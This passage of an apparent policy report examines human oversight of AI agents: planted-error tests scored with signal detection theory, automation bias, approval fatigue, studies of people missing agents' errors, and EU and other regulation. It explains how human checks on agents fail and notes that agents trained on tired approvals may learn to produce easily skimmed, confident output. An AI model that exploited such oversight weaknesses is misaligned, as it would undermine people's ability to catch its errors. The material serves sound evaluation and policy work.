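| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, as her role requires | Her manager rewards her for seeing more patients | Compare her decisions with and without the target |

On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for preventing the harm. A hospital that blames a doctor for an order she could not cancel is therefore blaming the wrong person.

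Some measures help with one condition and harm another. Making doctors explain their decisions may keep them attentive, but if they have to file a report each time they override the assistant, they may let a doubtful order pass. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, links self-control to having a stimulating task and some independence.

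Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough in a given setting. Evaluators can use the conditions to identify why oversight might fail, but not to estimate how often it will.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. According to Sterz and colleagues, it is most likely with a system that usually works well, because people can then reasonably turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they may stop checking altogether. Improving an agent can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

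Approval fatigue occurs when an agent asks for permission so often that people stop reading the requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. These habits may explain part of Claude Code's high approval rate.

Approval requests can also fail to show users what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

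### A test with planted errors

The hospital can measure oversight by planting errors in the assistant's orders and counting how many the doctors stop. It should do this in a simulated clinic, with actors and invented records, so that no faulty order reaches a patient.

Suppose 20 doctors each hold ten consultations of about 15 minutes, and the assistant prepares five orders in each. The evaluators put errors in 100 of the 1,000 orders, drawing on the hazards the clinic's staff have already listed. Some errors should be obvious, and others should pass every automatic check. Some should be omissions, such as a missing blood test. Pharmacists confirm that the other 900 orders are correct. The doctors know that the assistant can make mistakes, as they would in a real clinic, but they are not told how many errors there were until afterwards.

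The doctors stop 60 of the 100 wrong orders, a hit rate of 0.6. They also stop 90 of the 900 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 0.1. Both figures matter because doctors who stopped every order would catch every error, but the clinic could not function.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it for overseers, because it separates their ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from their general readiness to object. The measure of ability is called sensitivity, or d′:

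d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. Since z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28, d′ is about 1.5. A d′ of zero would mean the doctors could not tell wrong orders from right ones. If the orders were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.3 to 1.8, but each doctor contributes 50 orders, so it should be wider.

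The readiness to object is called the criterion, c:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

In the example, c is about 0.5. A positive value means the doctors lean towards approving orders. The next table compares them with doctors who have the same sensitivity but a different criterion, and with doctors who approve everything.

| Doctors | Wrong orders stopped | Correct orders stopped | Share of decisions that are right | d′ | c |
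|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 87% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Quicker to object | 80 of 100 | 220 of 900 | 76% | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Slower to object | 40 of 100 | 33 of 900 | 91% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Approving everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90% | none | none |

The share of right decisions makes doctors who approve everything look better than those who catch 60 errors. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, warns against this measure for the same reason. It adds that testing people on only one kind of item, such as wrong orders, cannot separate ability from bias.

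The hospital still has to decide which criterion it wants. Moving from the first row to the second catches 20 more errors but causes 130 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if missing one error is worse than 6.5 unnecessary stops. Missing a drug allergy is clearly worse than that, but missing a repeated blood test probably isn't, so the hospital should report the two kinds of error separately.

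For each of the 40 errors that the doctors missed, the evaluators can use screen recordings and interviews to find which step failed. If the doctors never looked at the faulty line in 25 of the 40 cases, the hospital should change the screen. If they usually saw the line but thought it was correct, they need training or better information.

### Time pressure, long sessions and rare errors

A quiet session of two and a half hours is easier than a day in a busy clinic. The evaluators can test the effect of time pressure by randomly assigning some consultations to a shorter slot and comparing the results. They should also count a catch as a miss if it comes after the nurse would have given the injection. If 12 of the 60 catches came that late, the useful hit rate is 48%.

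Tests with long sessions need to compare early and late performance. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) uses signal detection theory to examine the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during a long watch. Suppose the hit rate falls from 70% in the first hour to 50% in the last. If the false alarm rate also falls, from 16% to 6%, d′ stays at about 1.5. The doctors can still tell the orders apart as well as before, but they have become less willing to object, and clearer rules about when to stop an order might help. If the false alarm rate stays at 16%, d′ falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The doctors have become worse at telling the orders apart, and breaks are a more promising remedy.

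Rare errors are the hardest to include in a test. One order in ten is wrong in the test, but perhaps one in 1,000 would be wrong in the clinic. If doctors in the clinic caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as in the test, they would stop about 100 of every 1,000 orders, and usually all of those orders would be correct. They would soon learn to object less often, so the test probably overstates the share of errors they would catch.

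A fully realistic test would need 100,000 orders to include 100 errors. A more practical version gives more doctors a long run of correct orders and then a single wrong one. The evaluators can then compare the hit rate on the wrong order with the hit rate in the main test. If the rate on the wrong order is much lower, the hospital should use that rate in its release decision.

### What happened when people supervised agents

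Several experiments have tested people in this way, mostly with agents that write code or use a web browser. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, a browser agent that lets users edit its plan, approve its actions and take over. All the participants worked at a large technology company and knew about such agents.

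In the first study, participants used the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. A flowchart displayed its steps, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People identified 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between the three designs, so these percentages allow only a rough comparison.

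In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the original display with one that combined the specification with links to the agent's full record. Each person judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

| Result | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
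| Wrong answers that people caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved time but did not help people catch any more errors, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With the original display, d′ was about 1.5, as in the hospital example, but two false alarms are too few for a precise figure. Participants could search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which few people would do in everyday use. This may have hidden a difference between the displays.

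Programmers supervising a coding agent did no better. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and contained a "silent" defect that passed the check in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

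Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking people whether they feel in control therefore cannot replace the test. Time spent was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Looking longer may have helped them find the defects, but fixing a defect also takes time.

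A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed the check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true effect may be much smaller. The result is still a good reason for evaluators to plant some errors after a run of correct work, when people are least likely to be careful.

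Python skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. A hospital should therefore not assume that a doctor who uses the assistant every day is good at supervising it.

Watching an agent can also narrow what a person notices. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and eight while watching a recording of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator. They could pause the recording, or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent.

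With the agent, people avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often than they did alone, four equally often and two less often. Avoidance of pre-ticked boxes and similar defaults rose from 33% to 80%. But they often avoided manipulation by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, without recognising the trick. They reported noticing slightly fewer manipulations than when they worked alone, and several had looked only at the product the agent chose. One later realised that the agent had chosen a smaller pack than they would have bought.

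All three teams gave people an agent's finished or recorded work for at least part of their research, but experienced users also supervise in other ways. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran, and reviewed the result. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, a shortcut that would miss Dissanayake and colleagues' silent defects. A trial of a collaborative agent should let people use all four forms of supervision, because setting a good limit beforehand may prevent an error that nobody would catch in review.

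### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents wear down the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can read them, so people fall back on quick judgments. As the agent does more of the work, people also get less practice and lose the knowledge they need to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system becomes more capable.

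They also warn that training the next version of the agent on approvals from tired people, or on ratings from flattered people, could make it produce more of what those people approved or rated highly, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. The costs in the table are judgments about how each would affect the hospital.

| Remedy | Example | Likely cost |
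|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The doctor records her own view before seeing the assistant's | Extra time on each decision |
| Decision design | The assistant asks for approval only where judgment matters, and groups related orders | Some actions go ahead without a check |
| Monitoring of behaviour | The hospital plants errors during normal use, or tracks whether reviews get shorter | Staff may see it as surveillance |
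| Training and exercises | Doctors regularly work without the assistant | Slower clinics on those days |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | More staff |
| Role design | The overseer does not benefit from approving the output, and has no target for speed | Separate staff, who know the patient less well |

They acknowledge that monitoring data could end up in performance reviews, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. In a hospital, planting errors during normal use would also require a reliable way to remove each one before it could affect a patient.

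Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that explanations are necessary, but note that a tired person may not read them and may be misled by them. The results with Magentic-UI support this, since a clearer display raised confidence without increasing the number of errors caught. The third is that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet shown this and that existing rules require oversight.

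The evidence that supervising an agent causes lasting decline is weaker than the evidence that people supervise badly. Much of the evidence for decline comes from older kinds of automation, or from people who used AI to write and solve problems rather than to supervise an agent. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of agents were no worse at fixing defects than others, though 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. Practice and feedback may improve oversight, at least over an hour or two.

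A developer could check whether using its agent makes people worse at spotting errors by running the planted-error test before they start using the agent and again six months later. The second run would use new errors of similar difficulty, and both runs would include a comparison group that never uses the agent, as in the test of unaided skill. If the users' d′ falls and the comparison group's does not, the agent is eroding the skill its approval depends on.

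### Checklists, tests and false assurance

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies from around the world and argued in 2021 that requiring human oversight can do harm. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the criticism, there is little evidence that people can reliably correct AI systems, and nominal human oversight may make a flawed system look legitimate. Green wanted institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

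Defenders of oversight have some evidence too. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and research on how to help them do so. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly defines effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Anyone who accepts either standard accepts much of Green's point, because an overseer who changes nothing would meet neither.

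The remaining disagreement is about what to do when nobody has measured the effect. Green's position is more convincing for a release decision. In the experiments above, people caught 54% of a browser agent's wrong answers and fixed 39% of a coding agent's silent defects. Oversight at that level prevents some harm, but a hospital could not rely on it to stop nearly every dangerous order.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking whether oversight is adequate. One is to have an auditor work through a checklist that covers, for instance, whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. The other is to observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors and intervene correctly.

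| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| What it costs | An auditor's time and some paperwork | Participants, realistic tasks, and specialists in research with people |
| What it can prove | That the training, instructions and controls exist | How often these people caught these errors under these conditions |
| What it leaves open | Whether anyone would use the stop button in time | Whether the result holds for other settings, staff or versions of the agent |

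Langer and colleagues give no prices, but the hospital can roughly estimate the cost. Its basic test would take about 50 hours of doctors' time, with 20 doctors spending two and a half hours each, plus the cost of actors, pharmacists and analysis. A small clinic could hardly afford to repeat the test after every update. Langer and colleagues also point out that some duties have no agreed right answer to test against, such as correcting unfair decisions when people disagree about what is fair.

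They suggest combining the checklist with the planted-error test, using the test where the checklist does not give a clear result. A hospital should go further when its safety case depends on a person catching a serious error. It can start with the checklist, because testing doctors is pointless if they have no working cancel button, and then run the planted-error test for the most dangerous hazards even if every item on the checklist is met. Smaller clinics could share one test if they use the same version of the assistant in similar conditions.

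If the doctors catch too few errors, the hospital can improve the screen, the training or the workload and test again. If they still catch too few, the hospital has to stop counting the doctor's check as a safeguard. It would then have to either stop using the assistant for those orders or add another effective safeguard, such as a pharmacist's review or an automatic block on orders that conflict with a recorded allergy.

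## What laws and general standards require and leave out

A hospital can use the planted-error test to find out whether its doctors miss too many of the assistant's mistakes. It is unclear whether any law requires the hospital or the assistant's developer to find this out before release. The closest requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, under which developers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Many collaborative agents, including most that write text or code, are not in this category.

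### Which agents count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The table applies these rules to some of the agents discussed earlier.

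| Agent | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cook in a video game | Not high-risk | Neither a regulated product nor a listed use |
| Coding agent | Usually not high-risk | Writing software is not a listed use |
| Agent that drafts planning reports | Usually not high-risk | Town planning is not a listed use |
| Agent that gives planners more or fewer applications according to their accuracy | High-risk | The employment uses include allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour |
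| Hospital assistant that prepares drug orders | High-risk | Software meant to guide treatment is normally a medical device that needs independent assessment |

A planning agent can therefore become a high-risk system when it starts dividing work between colleagues, even if its underlying model stays the same. A developer that adds this feature in an update may have to meet all the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

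The Act exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, or prepares material for a person's assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles individuals. An agent might qualify if it tidies a recruiter's interview notes, but not if it ranks the candidates. Collaborative agents can easily lose the exemption, because even deciding which notes to put first influences the recruiter.

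*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A system counts only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for user assistance, convenience or efficiency do not count. An agent designed to stop a lift when a door fails would meet the definition, but one that helps an engineer plan lift repairs probably would not. The change does not help the developer of the hospital assistant, because the assistant is itself a medical device.

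### Article 14, duty by duty

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), Article 14 makes providers responsible for design and information and leaves some operating measures to deployers. The table shows how each duty applies to the hospital.

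| Duty | In the hospital | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively during use | A changed dose stands out on the screen | How many errors people have to catch |
| Aim oversight at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse | The developer plans for a hurried doctor who approves without reading | Harms of other kinds, such as a division of work that doctors resent |
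| Match the measures to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting | The developer builds a cancel button, and the hospital arranges for a pharmacist to check injections | How much protection each measure has to add |
| Enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when it goes wrong | Doctors know that the assistant may misread scanned letters | Whether they have time to look |
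| Enable them to remain aware of automation bias | Training covers it | Whether awareness reduces the bias |
| Enable them to interpret the output correctly | The screen shows where each test result came from | How to check that they do |
| Enable them to reject the output, override it or reverse it | The doctor restores her own dose | What happens to later work that relied on the output |
| Enable them to intervene or stop the system safely | Stopping the assistant leaves no half-finished orders | How quickly it has to stop |

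Article 14 also covers systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is the only requirement in the article that specifies a number of reviewers, and it applies to a system that produces a single output for review.

Other articles also require a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it does not make the employer ask how they would like to divide the work with the system.

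Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks and to test the system before release against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. These thresholds closely resemble the hospital's written pass marks. But the provider chooses the measures, and Article 9 does not expressly require any of them to assess how the human and AI perform together. A provider might test only how often the assistant proposes the wrong drug, and not how often a doctor then signs the order.

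The Act also lets developers test high-risk systems in real conditions before release, with safeguards such as participants' informed consent. The European Union's amendment extends this option to regulated products such as medical devices, which makes a trial of the hospital assistant easier to arrange but does not require one.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, gives delays of 16 and 12 months, which move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, compliance was harder than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

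Sources give different dates for the amendment because they refer to different steps. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports the final vote in mid-June, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 24 July. It came into force on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms.

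In December 2026, then, Article 14 does not yet bind the developer of the hospital assistant or of the agent that allocates planning applications. Some of the Act's general rules already apply, whether or not an agent is high-risk:

- Developers have to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Employers have to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the amendment they had to *ensure* a sufficient level of it.
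- Nobody may use manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a person's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.
- Except for medical or safety reasons, nobody may use AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices. An office agent that adapted to a colleague's anger in this way would break the rule.

### The draft European standard on oversight

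Developers usually look to technical standards for details that a law leaves out. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft contains requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, and is not specific to any sector.

The contents list, which the German standards body published in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has headings for three kinds of oversight measure. In the hospital they might work as follows:

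- **Retrospective review.** A pharmacist goes through the day's orders after the clinic closes.
- **Alert-triggered intervention.** The system warns the doctor when an order conflicts with a recorded allergy.
- **Continuous monitoring.** Someone watches what the assistant does throughout the consultation.

Four more headings name functions for the person who intervenes: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. The last presumably covers stopping the system without creating a new danger.

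Several other headings deal with problems that arise when a teammate is also the overseer. "Overload and conflict" could cover a doctor who has to listen to a patient and watch the assistant at the same time. Two others cover the time available to react and cases where a person cannot intervene in real time. Another covers testing for automation bias, which goes further than Article 14's duty to keep people aware of it. Judging by the page numbers, the clause on automation bias testing takes up less than a page, while the clauses on remote biometric identification take up about two.

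No heading mentions teamwork, preference data or shared tasks. This is only weak evidence of a gap, because the headings don't show everything the clauses contain. The clause on overload might require a trial with working doctors, and the one on automation bias might specify planted errors. Equally, a developer might be able to satisfy either clause with a paragraph of documentation.

These functions suit some kinds of collaboration poorly. A person can easily disregard or reverse an output when the agent delivers one finished answer. But suppose an agent estimates the traffic from a new estate, a planner uses the estimate to choose a road layout, and the agent then works out the costs of that layout. Reversing the traffic estimate would remove the basis for the planner's choice. A standard for collaborative agents would need to cover how people trace and undo work that both the person and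 the agent have built on.

DIN lists the public enquiry on the draft as closing on 7 October 2026 and sells the text from €105.20. No result was publicly available in early December. If the vote is positive, publication may follow quickly. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the standards bodies have agreed to let key AI drafts be published after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual second vote.

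Once published, the standard would take full legal effect only after the European Commission checks that it matches the Act and cites it in the Official Journal. Regulators would then presume that a developer who follows the standard complies with the duties it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. If the standard does not require a trial with people, a developer could gain this presumption without running one.

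### International standards for oversight and teamwork

ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, are working on oversight and teamwork separately. ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, covers human control and monitoring throughout a system's life and applies to every type of organisation. It is listed as a draft. It went to a 12-week ballot on 24 November 2025, and the German catalogue gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the national enquiry. It offers guidance rather than requirements, so a company could not fail an audit against it as it could against a standard with mandatory clauses.

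Three other projects are about teams of people and machines. *Framework for human-machine teaming* (ISO/IEC 25589) will define terms, technical characteristics and design principles. ISO/IEC 42109, a technical report, will collect examples of people and machines working together. Both are committee drafts. The newest project, *Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming* (ISO/IEC 25880), will contain requirements as well as advice, but work on it began only in June 2026.

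These projects suggest that standards bodies are paying attention to AI teammates. Their published scopes do not mention trials, preference data or fairness between team members, but the scopes are only a few sentences long and the full texts may cover these topics. A framework that only defines terms would still be useful, because existing schemes use the same terms in different ways.

ISO is also drafting an ergonomics standard, 9241-812, on how people interact with robots and other intelligent or autonomous systems. It is for ergonomists and interface designers, and its scope excludes ethical and political questions. It may help a developer design a clear handover between the agent and a human colleague, but it is unlikely to settle how much of the work each should do.

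### The United States, Singapore and China

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations define the roles of people and AI, assess their oversight processes, evaluate bias and give users a way to report problems. It also recommends that evaluations involving people use participants who represent the relevant population. This is closer to a user trial than anything in Article 14, but organisations decide whether to hold one.

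NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework in September 2026, along with a concept note on applying it to critical infrastructure. The page has a new title because, after an executive order that autumn, US agencies began writing "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI.

NIST's newer work on agents mostly concerns security. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes a programme on whether agents can work with other systems, prove their identity and operate securely. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act. Teams need these controls to know which agent changed a file and on whose authority, but the controls do not measure whether the change helped.

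An earlier request for comments, summarised by the law firm Pillsbury, covered human supervision and the rules for referring a problem to a person. It treated these, along with access controls and accountability, as ways to manage an agent's behaviour.

NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) may be the agency's most promising document for human-AI teams. Uplift usually means how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, and researchers often measure it for dangerous tasks. The same comparison would measure how much the planner gains from working with an agent, but not the team's synergy. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

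US industry regulators can go further. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI agents. The OCC suggests that controls could increase with the consequences of failure, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework's sixteen components include testing and two forms of human control, approving an agent's actions and monitoring them, but none is about teamwork or users' preferences.

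Singapore's media and technology regulator launched a voluntary framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do, choose the points at which a person must approve its actions, test it before release and train its users. It also notes that people may approve actions out of habit, and recommends checking whether oversight works. Unlike most of the other documents, it distinguishes people who only interact with an agent, such as customers, from those who use it in their own work, and warns that the second group may lose basic skills. But it does not recommend that developers measure that loss or find out how users want to share tasks with an agent.

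China has binding rules on some of these subjects. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cover systems that assign work, such as orders for delivery drivers. Companies must protect workers' rights when they design how these systems allocate orders and set pay and hours. They must also review their algorithms regularly and let users switch off personalised recommendations. China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit discrimination, but they apply to services for the public, so they would not cover a company's internal planning agent.

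In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. These provisions address user autonomy more directly than most Western rules do, but they concern companionship rather than shared work.

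### What each measure asks for

The next table compares the measures with four kinds of evidence from earlier sections. For the unfinished standards, it describes only the published headings or scope.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Trials with users | Preference data | Fairness within a team | Tests of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law; duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Testing required, but not expressly with users | No | Duties on bias; no limit on unequal help or waiting | No test, but a ban on harmful manipulation |
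| prEN 18229-3 | Draft after public enquiry | A heading on testing for automation bias | No heading | No heading | Headings on overriding and reversing outputs |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft guidance | Not in its scope | Not in its scope | Not in its scope | Not in its scope |
| ISO/IEC 25589 and 25880 | In development | Not in their scopes | Not in their scopes | Not in their scopes | Not in their scopes |
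| NIST risk framework | Voluntary | If held, participants should be representative | User feedback, but no comparison of agents | Bias between groups only | No |
| OCC framework | Guidance for bank examiners | A component on testing | No component | No component | No component |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Tests of the agent and checks on oversight | No | No | A warning about lost skills, but no test |
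| China's 2022 algorithm rules | Law | Regular reviews, but no user trials | No | Protection for workers who receive tasks | An option to switch off personalisation, but no test |

Preference data is the clearest omission. Several measures deal with bias or human control, but none clearly requires developers to ask people which agent they would rather work with or which parts of the job they want to keep.

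### Is there a gap?

Some people would object that the table looks for the wrong things, because a law can apply to teamwork without mentioning it. If an agent could endanger patients by restoring a dose that a doctor had corrected, Article 9 already requires its developer to foresee and address that risk, even though it arises only in collaboration. Discrimination law applies to an employer whether a manager or an agent assigned the work.

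Some laws also address people and machines working together. Aviation regulators have proposed detailed rules for collaborative AI, and US medical regulators have drafted guidance on testing how clinicians use it. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require some autonomous machines to respond appropriately to people and tell operators what they are going to do and why. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires companies such as delivery platforms to evaluate, with workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. An agent that allocates planning applications inside a council would affect staff in much the same way, but the directive covers only digital labour platforms.

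These examples show that collaborative agents are subject to rules, but following the rules does not necessarily produce the evidence needed for a release decision. For example, the developer of the agent that drafts planning reports with a council's staff in an EU country has to disclose that the agent is an AI, comply with data protection law and avoid seriously harmful manipulation. The council has to support its staff's understanding of AI. Both could meet these requirements without testing the agent with any planners.

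The ban on manipulation can leave much of an agent's influence on people outside the law. In the earlier bypass example, the agent could change many planners' choices through something other than its arguments. To enforce the ban, a regulator would also have to show that the technique was manipulative or deceptive and that significant harm was reasonably likely. The ban would therefore do little to protect a planner who chose a defensible road for reasons she didn't notice.

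If the agent also allocates applications according to each planner's accuracy, the high-risk duties will apply from December 2027. The developer will have to manage risks, examine bias in its data and make human oversight possible. The developer won't have to compare the team's performance with that of the planner working alone and the AI working alone, or guarantee Chloe a minimum share of the work.

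A more serious problem is that some laws relax their requirements when a person takes part. The EU's data protection law gives special protection against significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act can exempt a system that only prepares material for a person to assess. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, do not cover decisions where a person understands and reviews the output and has the authority to change the result.

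Such exemptions are reasonable because a person who really makes the decision can correct the machine. But in the experiments on oversight, people often missed the agents' errors. A collaborative agent almost always works with a person. If regulators accept that person's presence without requiring evidence that she can catch errors, the agents that depend most on human judgment may face the lightest checks. California's rule is better than a bare requirement for a human reviewer because it specifies what the reviewer must know and do, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how well she does it.

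Developers' public documents suggest that many do not voluntarily fill the gap. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had disclosed. The researchers found no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 agents with the greatest autonomy came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the model behind it.

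These figures measure disclosure rather than testing, since a company may run tests that it doesn't publish. They also describe products from 2025. But a council choosing an agent can only use the evidence it can see, and a published safety test might cover cyberattacks or harmful requests without including a human partner. The AI Act will help somewhat with high-risk systems. Their developers will have to give deployers information on accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, and keep test records for the authorities, but they will not have to publish the full results.

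The law therefore leaves a gap, and its size depends on the agent. For the hospital assistant, the law will require risk management, testing and effective oversight, and a regulator could reasonably interpret "effective" to mean that the developer needs evidence from doctors using it at work. But the law does not explicitly require that evidence or set a pass mark. For most office agents, the law does not require any evaluation of the human-AI team.

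Lawmakers don't necessarily need to require everything in the table. Laws rarely insist that people like a product, and compulsory preference surveys could become a formality. Workers can also influence the choice of software in other ways. German works councils, for example, have a right of co-determination over systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which gives them more power than a questionnaire would. The case for a legal duty is much stronger when a developer relies on a person to prevent serious harm. The developer should then have to show that people similar to the intended users can prevent that harm.
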